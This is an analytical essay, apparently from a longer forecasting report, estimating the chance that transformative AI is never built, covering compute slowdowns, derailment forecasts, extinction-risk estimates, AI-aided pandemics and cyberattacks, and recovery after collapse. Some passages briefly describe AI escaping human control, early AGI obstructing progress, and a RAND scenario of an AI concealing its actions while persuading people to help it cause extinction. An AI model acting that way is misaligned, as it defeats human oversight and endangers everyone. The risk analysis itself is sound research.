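If AI progress plateaued today, the cause would probably be slower growth in computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the longest software tasks the system can complete with a given reliability. Since 2019, the horizon and the computing power used for research and training have both grown exponentially. In the paper's model, better algorithms come from experiments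 that need computing power, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore halve the horizon's growth rate.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years late. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress needed would happen during the slowdown. TAI is harder than either milestone and could be delayed even longer.

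They tested their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. One straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted all the groups well, apart from some levelling off among the largest models, but they say the evidence is not decisive. Their model also assumes that research is limited by the supply of computing power and not by the supply of researchers, so it excludes a world in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing the research.

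The forecast assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every seven months, but FutureSearch reports that the doubling time had fallen to four months by April 2026, so AI may well be able to complete month-long tasks before the slowdown begins. In the model, algorithms would keep improving even if computing power stopped growing, but ever more slowly, which is one way a plateau could stretch from years into decades.

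### The 38% that concerns 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included several of these setbacks in one calculation for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated the probability of what they call transformative AGI by 2043, meaning AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, at scale. This is a higher bar than TAI. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, and got 0.4%. Five of the ten are the chances of avoiding a derailment. They also gave a second set of probabilities for 2100.

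| Derailment avoided | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 72% |

The war figure combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly over Taiwan, with a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. The pandemic figure includes 5% each for natural and engineered outbreaks. The two figures for deliberate slowing are acknowledged guesses. "Delay caused by AI" covers early AGI systems that obstruct further progress or persuade people to stop.

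Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 62% chance that something would derail transformative AGI by 2043, but only 28% by 2100. If these events were all permanent, the figure for 2100 should be at least as high, because there are 57 more years in which one could happen. It is lower because a war in 2035 that delayed AI by fifteen years could prevent transformative AGI by 2043 but would have little effect on whether it is built by 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that by 2100 such events matter only if they leave a lasting inability to build the technology or a lasting lack of interest in it. The 28% still includes some temporary setbacks late in the century, such as a war in the 2090s.

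The exposure formula converts the 62% chance of derailment into an increase in the chance that transformative AI is never built. If every derailment caused a 20-year delay, and the risk of an event that permanently prevents AI were 0.2% a year, the chance of never building it would rise by about 2.4 percentage points.

One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of enough steps will produce a tiny number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that their low result is partly "by construction". They mention Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six hurdles with a 50% chance of clearing each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles has a better than even chance at the sixth. Such a calculation can also leave out other routes to the same result.

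They reply that their steps are too general to exclude many routes, and that they did adjust their estimates for earlier steps succeeding. For instance, they raised the risks of war and regulation because a world close to AGI would be tenser. They also note that the same method gives 41% for 2100, so it doesn't force a low answer.

The reply defends the method fairly but doesn't settle whether the particular numbers are right. The chance of a depression comes straight from the historical rate, but it should be lower in a world that has already avoided a war over Taiwan, one of the most likely causes of a depression. This error is small, because removing depressions altogether would only raise the chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to 40%. Dependence between the other rows matters more. If the five figures were not properly conditional, that chance could be anywhere from 15%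 to 70%. The list also has no row for events that would speed AI up, such as a war scare that brings in government money.

The 38% chance of avoiding derailment also depends on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumption that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would come in the last few years, when even a short delay would miss the deadline. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to cut the derailment odds substantially. Spread evenly over 20 years, their figures imply a derailment risk of about 5% a year, or 22% over five years.

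## Extinction and collapse from causes other than AI

Human extinction would permanently prevent TAI, whereas a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip plants would only postpone it. The length of time humans have already survived limits how high the extinction risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes can be. The record is far too short to set such a limit for dangers that people have created, chiefly nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and most of the available estimates for these are forecasters' judgements.

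### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the natural extinction rate could be, given that humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. They assumed a constant yearly rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt). If natural causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of lasting this long would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 14,000 a year it would be about one in a million, and they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower than that. At 1 in 87,000 a year it would be 10%. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

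The estimates of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 a year for natural human extinction are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Over a century, they come to about 0.1% and 0.01%. Other evidence is consistent with these limits. Fossils suggest that mammal species die out at a rate of at most about 1 in 560,000 a year, and asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth roughly once in six million years. Supervolcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, more often than the 1 in 87,000 limit would allow if each one killed everybody, but people in South Africa thrived through the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

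One objection to inferring a low extinction risk from humanity's long survival is that we could not have observed anything else. If humans needed a long time to learn how to date fossils, then anyone able to ask the question would find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step at which a species becomes able to study its past. In their simplest version, the step has a constant chance of happening each year. Suppose it would take a million years on average, while natural disasters typically kill a species within a thousand years. Almost every species would die out before reaching the step. The few that reached it would have done so early, after about a thousand years, so they would look back on a short record of survival. Humanity's record is long, so it is still evidence of low risk. In this version, the correction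 raises the bound from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 53,000 at worst.

The correction becomes large only if the step takes a nearly fixed time. If the step took exactly 200,000 years, we could learn nothing about the risk from a record of that length. The three researchers find a nearly fixed time implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This variation is between groups of one species, so it is only modest evidence about how long another species might have taken.

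Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound applies to extinction but not collapse, and only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound ignores the fragility of modern civilization. A volcanic eruption that hunter-gatherers survived could still destroy the power grids and supply chains that AI research needs. The bound also does not apply to nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that at those odds, if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their near-certain upper bound.

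### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate attempt to estimate human-made risks was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored soon enough for rewards to motivate anyone, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

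In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the figures for other natural causes from a post by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The last row is a simple sum.

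| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | n/a | 0.0043% | n/a |
| Sum | 5.9% | 11.9% | 0.09% | 1.6% |

The sums are rough because medians don't strictly add up and each row has different experts. There were 13 nuclear experts, and only seven biology experts answered the final survey. The tournament did not ask for the chance of catastrophe or extinction from climate change, whose harms would come too slowly to meet the five-year test. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that two book-length treatments judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, while other researchers call the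 worst cases dangerously unexplored.

The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by more than seven for nuclear extinction. The institute suggests that they disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Climate modellers also disagree about nuclear winter. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, one team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, while another predicts much less soot and milder effects. Even the higher estimate would leave billions of people alive. Forecasters who doubted extinction pointed out that most of the bombs would fall in the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or Arctic tundra.

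The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would want to, since nobody can control whom a disease infects. Historical rates offer some guidance, but only for smaller events. Teams commonly estimated the historical chance of a disease killing 1% of humanity within five years at about 0.3% a year, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The forecasts for natural pathogens were lower, at 3.6% from superforecasters and 8.1% from biology experts, because most forecasters thought medicine had made such deaths much less likely.

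In a newer study that covers only nuclear war, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), 110 experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and 41 superforecasters gave 1%. That 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, whose superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that would kill some 800 million people by 2050. The five extra years can't explain why the far deadlier event got the higher probability. The samples may have differed, or opinions may have changed, but either way a twofold difference between such estimates deserves little weight.

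### Extinction caused by AI does not belong in the never share

The headline figures for extinction are much higher than the sums in the table. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gives a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, counting both extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, including a collapse without recovery.

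Using one of these figures as the probability that TAI is never built would wrongly include many histories in which it was built. Much of the risk comes from advanced AI escaping human control, which can happen only after someone builds it, and such AI would nearly always be transformative by any definition. AI accounts for 10 of Ord's 16.7 percentage points. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

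If a forecaster accepts Ord's numbers and thinks TAI will certainly arrive unless some other catastrophe comes first, the probability that TAI never arrives is at most 6.7%, and the probability that it does is at least 93.3%. If the forecaster instead reports Ord's full 16.7%, including the risk from AI, as the probability of "never", the two probabilities add up to at least 110%.

Treating total extinction risk as the chance that transformative AI is never built also gets the direction of change wrong. Hadshar describes a survey taken after the tournament in which superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Someone who comes to expect AI sooner may therefore raise their estimate of total extinction risk, but should lower the chance they give to AI never being built,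 because other catastrophes have less time to happen first.

The probability that transformative AI is never built includes one kind of AI risk, a catastrophe involving AI that is not yet transformative, such as a pandemic that a chatbot helped someone engineer.

Subtracting AI's share from the headline figures leaves about 0.6% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts, while adding up the individual non-AI causes gives 0.09% and 1.6%. The organisers asked about the total separately, so participants may have allowed for causes that nobody listed. The gap could also come from subtracting one group's median from another's. It seems best to keep both sets of estimates.

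### From a century to a year

The figure needed for a competing-risks calculation is a yearly hazard. If an event has probability p over T years and its hazard h is constant, then h = −ln(1 − p)/T. The tournament's forecasts cover the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, so the experts' 1.6% (1.56% before rounding) gives

h = −ln(1 − 0.0156)/78 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, uses 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78), which gives nearly the same answer. The chance of the event within the next n years is 1 − exp(−hn), which for 20 years is 1 − exp(−0.004), or 0.4%. The table makes this calculation for each estimate, spreading Ord's 6.7% over 100 years.

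| Estimate, leaving out AI | Yearly hazard | 5 years | 20 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters, sum of causes | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| Extinction, superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.008% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Extinction, experts, sum of causes | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Extinction, experts, total minus AI | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
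| Catastrophe, superforecasters, sum of causes | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Catastrophe, experts, sum of causes | 0.16% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 11.4% |

The extinction rows are too low for the never share because they leave out collapses from which the survivors never recover. The catastrophe rows are almost certainly too high, because the never share should include only catastrophes that end advanced technology for good, and an event that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people. Ord's figure comes closest to the right quantity, although it also includes lasting tyrannies, under which someone might still build TAI.

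The percentages in the table assume that TAI does not arrive in the meantime. With a TAI hazard of 10% a year, Ord's estimate of about 0.07% a year gives a 0.07/(10 + 0.07), or 0.7%, chance that a catastrophe of the kind he describes ever comes first. With a TAI hazard of 2% a year, the chance is 3.3%. The experts' estimate of 0.02% a year gives chances of 0.2% and 1%, respectively. A permanent hazard of 0.2% a year, a round number of the sort often used in illustrations, would be about three times Ord's estimate and ten times the experts'.

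Assuming a constant annual risk probably overstates the chance of extinction in the next few years. The superforecasters put nuclear extinction at 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100, which implies an annual risk about ten times higher after 2050 than before 2030. The nuclear experts' forecasts imply a three- to fourfold rise. For nuclear catastrophe, however, both groups' medians imply a lower annual risk after 2050 than before. Perhaps the forecasters expect later wars to be deadlier, though some of the pattern may come from rounding such small numbers.

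### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no theory, and they consider the tournament's numbers to be guesses. They exempt asteroids from this criticism because astronomers can count small impacts and use physics to work out the frequency of large ones.

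The historical record gives little basis for estimating the risk of extinction from nuclear war. Depending on how they counted, tournament forecasters took the historical rate of nuclear war to be zero, one or two events in 77 years, and there are no cases of a nuclear war leading to extinction. Models don't settle such matters either. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) found two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

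A good record on ordinary questions cannot show who is right about tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of everything, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, under a standard scoring rule, to be 95% sure that the better one scores higher. Giving both the same questions greatly reduces the role of luck, but by a rough calculation it would still take about 100,000. The same rule also sets no limit on the penalty for putting zero on something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give higher estimates.

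The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk a person saw. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument did not materially change either group's forecasts. The experts may also have been unusually worried already, since about 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

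The forecasters concede much of this. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers could be too high or too low. He still thinks it is very important to document the numbers and how they compare. Beard and colleagues add that people have to choose which dangers to work on, so they need some idea of their relative size. Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to such forecasts as research, but they object when governments use them to justify costly restrictions.

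The vagueness matters less for the probability that TAI is never built than it would for a law, provided TAI is near. With a TAI hazard of 10% a year, every extinction estimate in the table, and Ord's, implies a less than 1% chance that the catastrophe comes first, even though the hazards differ by a factor of about sixty. If the true extinction hazard were ten times Ord's, or 0.7% a year, that chance would be about 6%, or about 26% with a TAI hazard of 2% a year. Survival since 1945 is only weak evidence against an extinction hazard that high, because humanity would still have had a better than even chance of getting this far.

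## Catastrophes caused by AI before it becomes transformative

Estimates of extinction risk that exclude AI are slightly too low as estimates of the chance that transformative AI (TAI) is never built, because less advanced AI could help cause the catastrophe that prevents it. It could help someone engineer a pathogen, make attacks on power grids cheaper, or mislead the officers who watch for nuclear missiles. It could also cause a much smaller disaster that leads governments to ban further work. Most published forecasts concern disasters far too small to stop TAI directly, so using them to estimate the chance that it is never built takes guesswork.

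### Help with engineered pandemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that a language model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

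Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The experts' answers therefore imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. But some may have given the higher figure because they assumed an AI with such a score would also help a beginner with laboratory work.

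A trial by the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help novices complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to do the tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had the language models of summer 2025, a few with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without completed all three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

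Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the trial's results came out. Their median prediction for the success rate of the group with AI was 27%. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would have put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and at 1.3% if half the novices succeeded.

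The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger, or about people who already have some training. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that AI agents can already choose and operate some specialised biological software, a task that used to require an expert. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the estimates in the first survey running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

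A human-caused epidemic of the size in these surveys would not necessarily prevent transformative AI from ever being built. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and AI research continued. If one in a hundred such epidemics permanently ended advanced technology, the experts' 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic would imply a 0.003% annual risk of permanently losing advanced technology, and their 1.5% would imply 0.015%. The higher figure is about a fifth of the 0.07% a year that Ord's estimates imply for everything except AI. The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and it may change as AI improves, because tools that help novices could lead to many more small outbreaks without making the worst ones more likely.

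### Attacks on critical infrastructure

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-aided cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that lets AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them with little supervision. Its developers originally meant it for testing an organisation's own defences. Paired with open models, it works quickly, searches exhaustively and costs little to run.

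The NCSC added that the weaknesses were all familiar and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The evidence so far therefore shows more attacks, but not worse ones. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years.

Experts find more distant risks harder to judge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes experts' estimates of the harm from ransomware at three levels of AI capability. The estimates became more heavy-tailed at higher levels, with more of the probability on extreme losses. Nobody has yet observed the highest level, so the experts were extrapolating.

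It is hard to describe a cyberattack that would permanently prevent TAI on its own. A month without electricity could kill a great many people and shut down data centres, but engineers, factories and textbooks would survive. Cyberattacks could raise the chance that TAI is never built mainly by setting off a war or a ban.

### Errors in nuclear warning and command

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and didn't pass it on as real. AI could make such errors more likely, or leave less time to catch them.

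Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* argues that AI can raise the risk of escalation even if they keep that promise. Software that sorts intelligence and recommends actions shapes what leaders believe, and people under pressure tend to accept its output without checking it. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an enemy that used AI to disable one in a conventional war could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

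The risk of a mistaken nuclear launch depends on a country's procedures. Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes of a warning, while China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes shorter decision times as the most important way AI affects nuclear stability. It adds that a government may mistake a fault in its own AI system for an enemy's deception.

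The tournament's nuclear experts put the risk of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, or 0.007% a year. If AI tripled that risk, it would still be small, at 0.02% a year. Most of the nuclear risk to TAI would come from wars that leave survivors who never rebuild.

### A smaller disaster that provokes a ban

A disaster that frightens enough governments could stop AI research without threatening civilization. The smaller events in the pandemic surveys are therefore more relevant than one would expect from their death tolls. Suppose the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 1.5% and one in five leads to a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The yearly chance of a ban is then 0.3%, twenty times the 0.015% chance of a permanent catastrophe calculated above. If more than one in twenty of these bans lasted forever, an epidemic would be more likely to prevent TAI by causing a ban than through the disease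 itself.

One in five may be too high, because investigators would have to establish that AI had helped, which could take years or prove impossible, and rival governments would then have to agree on a response. After the Chernobyl accident, for example, Italy gave up nuclear power but France kept it. Governments might also respond to an AI disaster by building more AI. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, a bulletin from an accountants' institute, describes a British plan called Cyber Shield, which would respond to cyberattacks by using AI agents in national defence.

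### A hazard that grows until TAI arrives

In all these routes, the progress that brings TAI closer also makes the catastrophe more likely, which is not true of asteroids or volcanoes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) states that more capable systems create larger-scale risks. The NCSC applied this claim to cyberattacks in December 2026, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

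Suppose the hazard of a permanent catastrophe caused by pre-TAI AI is 0.1% in the first year and grows by 30% a year, and TAI arrives after ten years if nothing stops it. Both figures are invented, though at that rate the hazard takes about six years to grow fivefold, the same increase as in the experts' epidemic forecast. In the tenth year it is 0.1% × 1.3⁹, or 1.06%. The ten yearly hazards add up to

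0.1% × (1.3¹⁰ − 1)/0.3 = 4.26%,

so the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 1 − exp(−0.0426), or 4.2%. A constant hazard of 0.1% would give 1.0%. Nearly 60% of the growing risk falls in the last three years, when TAI is closest.

If transformative AI takes longer than ten years, the chance that an earlier AI catastrophe prevents it depends on what makes the hazard grow. The hazard may grow with the abilities of the best models, in which case slower progress also slows its growth. It may instead grow as existing tools spread to more people, which continues even when the best models stop improving.

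| Path to TAI | Constant hazard of 0.1% | Growing hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 20 years, with progress and the hazard both growing at half speed | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 20 years, with the hazard still growing 30% a year | 2.0% | 47% |
| 30 years, because progress stalls after year 10 and the hazard stays at 1.06% | 3.0% | 22% |

The 47% figure is hard to believe because it requires a hazard of nearly 15% in the final year from AI that still isn't transformative. The stall scenario is more plausible, because if progress plateaued just short of TAI, people would live for decades with systems capable enough to be dangerous, and even a constant annual risk would accumulate.

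If the risk of catastrophe depends on AI progress, the dates of TAI and catastrophe are also not independent. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the ten-year path and the half-speed path. Within the first ten years, a catastrophe happens in 4.2% of the fast histories and 1.8% of the slow ones. So 70% of the histories with a catastrophe in that decade are fast ones, in which TAI was at most ten years away when work began. As in the earlier case of the AI race, assuming independence would understate how close TAI was in the histories where catastrophe came first.

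### Whether the AI was already transformative

Arguably, an AI system that can end civilization is already transformative. Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the industrial revolution, and the end of civilization would be a larger change. On that reading, AI could not cause such a catastrophe before becoming transformative, because causing it would make the AI transformative. The risk would then add nothing to the probability that transformative AI is never built.

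This reading would count too many technologies as transformative. If Petrov had believed the alarm in 1983 and a nuclear war had followed, hardly anyone would call the Soviet satellites a transformative technology. They would have supplied one piece of false information, and the bombs would have done the damage. A chatbot that corrected a few mistakes in a terrorist's plan would have played a similar part. It's also odd for a forecast to count TAI as having arrived in a world where nobody is left to use it.

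These cases are easier to classify when AGI is defined by capability. A warning system that misreads a satellite signal, or a model that knows virology and little else, cannot do most economically valuable work, so it isn't AGI, and the catastrophe it causes comes before AGI.

An AI that took control of the world and set out to exterminate people by itself would already be transformative. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team found such an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. A system that could keep the necessary machinery running after society collapsed would pass nearly any capability test for AGI. Existential Risk Observatory's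 *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that extinction would be easy once people had lost control, because the AI could take as long as it liked. That objection also assumes an AI that has already taken control.

Catastrophes are hard to classify when they happen after an AI has a capability but before it is widely used. Suppose a laboratory builds an AGI in 2030, keeps it for internal use, and loses control of it in 2031 with fatal results. If arrival is defined by capability, AGI arrived before the catastrophe, but if it is defined by economic effect, TAI never arrived and the catastrophe counts toward the probability that TAI is never built. A system may also pass a capability test late. Samotsvety noted that judges in its Turing test might still be able to identify a system as an AI long after its abilities and economic value had become very high.

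A workable rule is to ask whether ordinary use of the system would have transformed the economy within a few years if the catastrophe had not happened. If so, TAI had in effect arrived. Otherwise, the catastrophe was a competing event. This rule counts the laboratory's AGI as TAI but not the warning system, though people will disagree about an AGI that the law forbids anyone to release.

The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI. If a tenth of that came from systems short of TAI, counting it would add 0.3 percentage points to the chance that TAI is never built. If a third did, it would add 1 point. By comparison, the domain experts gave 1.6 points to all the other causes combined.

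### AI that lowers the risk

AI could also prevent catastrophes before it becomes transformative. It may help researchers design vaccines, detect outbreaks sooner and find software flaws before attackers do. SIPRI credits AI with improving strategic warning, so an AI system might one day recognise a false alarm that a tired officer would have believed.

The evidence is best for software. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI now lets people find and fix flaws quickly (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Linux developers patched more than a thousand in one month. But David Chismon, another senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

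Defences against disease take longer still. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. AI can do little to shorten a clinical trial that has to wait for people to fall ill. Other precautions don't need AI. In the 2025 pandemic study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

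In the ten-year example, defences that stopped the hazard from growing after year five would cut the chance of catastrophe from 4.2% to 2.3%. Defences that also reduced older dangers would help further. But at Ord's 0.07% a year, all the dangers other than AI add only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, so even AI that removed them completely could not offset the 4.2%. If the growing hazard started at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, removing the other dangers would offset the AI-caused risk, which would be only about 0.4% over the decade.

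If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how capable AI has become, reaching transformative AI twice as fast roughly halves the total risk along the way, because the world spends half as long at each dangerous level of capability. The reduction is smaller if defences need time to catch up and laboratories release each new capability before hospitals, software firms and armed forces have adapted to the last one.

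## Whether a civilization rebuilt after collapse would reach advanced AI

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy industrial civilization and still leave millions of people alive. Such a collapse would prevent TAI permanently only if their descendants never rebuilt what was lost. To rebuild, enough people would have to survive, and they or their descendants would have to farm, industrialize, make electronics and build computers on the scale that advanced AI needs. If each of these five steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be 59%. That figure is probably too low, since a society that fails to industrialize in one millennium can try again in the next. It is more useful to ask whether anything could permanently block any of the steps.

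### How many people have to survive

Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction, estimates that humanity would need at least 100 to 1,000 survivors to have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. She thinks extinction within a generation is very unlikely after a catastrophe that kills 90% of humanity, even with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. She thinks it is fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, which would leave 800,000 people. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

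Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate places. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%, but this assumes that a group the size of a small city would nearly always die out.

Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed every group, such as a disease that refugees carried everywhere, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

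One to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills, land and tools to keep farming after a collapse. Their skills matter because people who depend on modern systems may not know how to live without them. As an example, Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic while the local Inuit thrived.

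Forecasters on Metaculus were more pessimistic in October 2025, putting the chance of human extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million at between 22% and 29% (*Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling*, 2021). The question covers every cause, including hostile AI, so the figure is a poor guide to what would follow a war or a pandemic.

### Farming began many times

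People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Near East, China and the Americas, within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. If farming had needed rare luck, it would not have happened so often in so short a time.

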